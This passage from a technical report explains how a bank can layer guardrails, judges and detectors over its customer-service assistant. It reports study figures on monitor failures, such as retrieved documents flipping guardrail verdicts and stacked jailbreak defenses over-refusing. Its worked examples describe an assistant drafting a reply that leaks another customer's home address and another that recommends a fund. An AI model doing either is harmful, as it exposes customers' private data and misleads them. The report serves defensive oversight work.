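The study concludes that no gatekeeper is best for every model. An LLM judge based on Claude Opus had a risk-weighted F1 of 0.998 on Llama 3.3 but only 0.256 on DeepSeek-R1, where the rules scored highest at 0.637, just ahead of GLiNER2 at 0.619.

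That last ranking depends on the one leaked card number. The risk-weighted score gives card numbers nine times the weight of names, and the rules scored perfectly on cards because they caught the single leak with no false flags. Without card numbers, GLiNER2 would score about 0.81 and the rules 0.52. This is a reason to report counts for each type of data beside any weighted score. The Opus judge's collapse on one model is better evidence than this ranking that a bank should repeat its tests when it changes the assistant's model.

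### A pipeline of rules and a model

Minko and colleagues measured how much rules add to a trained model. Their pipeline uses rules for formatted data such as card numbers and a model for names and addresses, then merges fragments that belong together. They tested it on synthetic Russian conversations, including 100 from banking support. The table shows the F1 scores on the banking conversations.

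| | Model alone | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard, compact version | 16.8% | 84.9% |
| GLiNER Guard Omni, larger version | 71.6% | 78.5% |
| GLiNER2 | 69.4% | 75.6% |

The compact model performed best in the pipeline, despite being by far the worst on its own. Rules handled the formatted data, where the model had been weakest. Merging spans also helped, because the model marked the city and street of an address separately, while the benchmark labels them as one span. Across the benchmark, the model's F1 for addresses rose from 0.5% to 65.9%.

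Other parts of the pipeline made results worse. Omni's F1 for names fell from 83.1% alone to 52.3% after merging. For phone numbers, the rules scored 60.4%, while Omni alone scored 87.2%. Choosing between rules and model for each type of data would probably have worked better than any pipeline in the table. Minko and colleagues built both the pipeline and the benchmark, so a bank should expect lower scores on its own conversations.

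### Routing to specialized guardrails

A bank could also send each conversation to a guardrail trained for the type of risk it presents. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained five small guardrails, each for an area such as cybersecurity or physical harm, and a router that selects which of them check a conversation. The system keeps every finding from the selected guardrails. If the router classifies a conversation as safe, none of them checks it.

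Routing barely helped on familiar kinds of data, where the F1 for identifying the type of violation was 72.2%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. It helped more on data from two sources that the researchers had kept out of training, where the best routed system scored 53.1% and the best single model 46.4%. For social risks such as hate speech, however, a single model did better than the specialist at both of the larger model sizes tested.

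Routing may be most useful when the policy changes. Mo and colleagues added new specialists without retraining the old ones, and updated the router with a fifth of the data. The bank could add a specialist for scams in the same way. It should still run its leak checks on every conversation, because a reply on any topic can contain an address, and a routing mistake would otherwise hide the leak.

### How retrieved documents change a verdict

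A judge needs the bank's product terms to recognize a wrong fee, but extra text can distort its verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guardrails on 6,795 harmful requests, with and without five related Wikipedia passages. The passages were harmless and should have made no difference, but on average they changed the verdict on 10.9% of the requests, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. When the guardrails judged replies to the requests, 8.4% of verdicts changed. The researchers labeled 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were from right to wrong.

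On harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, most of the changed verdicts were improvements. Harmless documents seem to make guardrails more likely to answer "safe", which corrects some false flags but also makes them miss some violations. A single document was enough to cause much of the effect. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents usually reduced the number of changed verdicts, but for four of the five guardrails that judged requests, a larger share of the remaining changes were mistakes. More reasoning helped one model only slightly.

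The bank can limit the problem by checking for investment advice and incorrect fees separately. Its judge can use only the customer's question and the reply to decide whether the reply contains investment advice. A second check, given only the relevant terms, can decide whether a stated fee is correct. Human labels for calibrating each check should come from runs where that check receives the same documents as in live use.

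### Choosing a response and a threshold

After a flag, the bank has five possible responses. Each has a different cost when the flag is false:

| Response | Suitable when | Cost of a false flag |
|---|---|---|
| Log | The harm is minor or the verdict is doubtful | Two minutes of a reviewer's time |
| Mask | One item is forbidden and the rest is fine | The customer doesn't see a detail she needed |
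| Rewrite | A permitted answer exists | A short delay and perhaps a vaguer answer |
| Block | No version is safe, or an action is irreversible | The customer gets no answer |
| Hand to a person | The case needs facts or authority the assistant lacks | Staff time and a wait |

Let C_FP be the cost of acting on an acceptable reply and C_FN the cost of letting a violation through. If the probability of a violation is *p*, acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when *p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP, which gives the threshold

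*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

Suppose wrongly blocking a reply costs the bank 5, mostly for the phone call that follows, and leaking a home address costs 495. The bank should block a reply when the probability of a leak is above 5 / 500, or 1%. For a level 1 violation that costs 15, the threshold is 5 / 20, or 25%. The formula assumes the action taken prevents all the harm, so it doesn't apply to logging, which prevents none.

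A classifier's score usually isn't this probability. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of violations and acceptable conversations gives a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. At the bank, acceptable conversations outnumber violations by 999 to 1, so the odds of a violation are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. That is just below the threshold for blocking a leaked address. The bank needs labels from its own traffic to convert scores into probabilities.

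It is hard to agree on how to weigh missed leaks against false flags, so some teams set a limit on false flags instead. When Hsu and Berlin raised this limit from 0.1% to 0.25% of conversations, GLiNER2-PII's recall on card numbers rose from 57% to 82%, while that of NVIDIA's model rose only from 69% to 71%. A fixed limit keeps the reviewers' workload predictable, but a leaked address counts the same as a leaked job title unless the bank sets a separate limit for each.

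### Delay, cost and false alarms

Each added layer can make the assistant slower, more expensive and more likely to block good replies. Delay is the easiest of these problems to address, because many checks can run at the same time. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, tested a guardrail that advises the assistant instead of blocking requests. If it detects a risk in the customer's request, it adds a short explanation to the prompt so that the assistant can answer more carefully. This added 2% to 3% to the average response time when 0.1% of requests were harmful, and 8% to 10% when 10% were harmful.

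Those figures seem to include second answers only for harmful requests. The guardrail wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless test requests, so the real delay could be several points higher. The assistant can begin its answer while the guardrail checks the request, which shortens the delay. However, checking requests can't catch cases where the assistant looks up the wrong customer's record.

Computing time depends mostly on which check reads every reply. Minko and colleagues processed 194 requests a second on one graphics processor, so the bank's 5,000,000 monthly replies would take about 7 hours. WildGuard, a larger guardrail, took 0.744 seconds per request, so the same replies would take 43 days if processed one at a time. Cascades have long been used for this reason. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces them to a 2001 system for recognizing objects in images, in which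 a first layer that used little computation rejected most of the negatives.

The objection about false alarms is stronger. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) combined seven defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules. Together, the defenses refused 83% of harmless test prompts, while the worst single defense refused 39%. When the defenses ran separately, at least one of them refused 60% of the prompts, so they also interfered with each other when combined. A bank that lets every detector block replies could block so many harmless ones that its assistant becomes unusable.

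The bank can avoid this by having most detectors log flags without blocking, and by judging each new layer on what it adds. In the example with shared errors, the first detector raises about 11 false flags for each violation it finds. The second adds 40 violations and 4,995 false flags, or about 125 for each new violation. Blocking on the second detector's flags is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 125 times as much harm as a false block. That may be true for a stranger's address but probably isn't for a vague remark about the share fund. The second detector could still be useful for selecting conversations for the judge or human reviewers.

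### Three conversations

The second Maria Lopez logs in as customer 8830 and asks where her new card will go. The assistant opens record 5521 and drafts "Your new card will go to 14 Mill Lane". A personal data detector flags the address, and a rule finds that the record doesn't match the login. Since this is a level 3 leak and the rule is rarely wrong, the system blocks the draft, tells her it can't confirm the address and transfers her to a person. The privacy team gets an alert the same day. A reviewer later confirms the violation from the masked text.

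Another customer asks what to do with his savings, and the assistant drafts "Move your savings into our share fund". The draft triggers no personal data rule, but a lightweight classifier gives it a borderline score for advice and passes it to the LLM judge. Given only the question and the draft, without any product documents, the judge labels the draft a recommendation. The assistant rewrites the reply to state the fund's charge and risk and to offer a call with an adviser. The system checks the new version before sending it and keeps the original draft for the violation count.

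A third customer, writing in imperfect English, asks for a refund of Tuesday's overdraft fee. The assistant politely explains the fee but doesn't offer a waiver. Every detector passes the reply, and so does the reviewer who reads it in the random sample, because nothing in it breaks a rule. At the end of the month, the bank includes the request in its counterfactual test, which finds that otherwise identical customers get waivers at different rates. The bank reports the gap and investigates its cause.

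### The monthly report

The bank's report for the month might contain these figures. Its guardrails stopped 700 replies, and reviewers read all of them.

| Figure | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate before guardrails acted | 0.10% (range 0.07% to 0.28%) | Human labels on samples of flagged and unflagged conversations |
| Violation rate in what customers received | 0.04% (range 0.01% to 0.22%) | The same estimate, minus the 600 violations that guardrails stopped |
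| Acceptable replies stopped | 100 of 700 stops | Human review of every stop |
| Level 3 violations confirmed | 14, of which 2 reached customers | Flags, samples and complaints; a minimum |
| Gap in fee waivers between names | 1.5 points (0.6 to 2.4) | Counterfactual test |
| Permitted questions not answered | 6 of 200 | Question bank |
| Conversations that a detector failed to process | 120 | Error logs |
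| Changes since last month | New judge version on the 12th | Release records |

The bank should report the first two rates separately because they can move in different directions. If the rate before guardrails doubles while the rate in what customers received stays the same, customers are no worse off, but the assistant has deteriorated and the bank now depends more on its guardrails.
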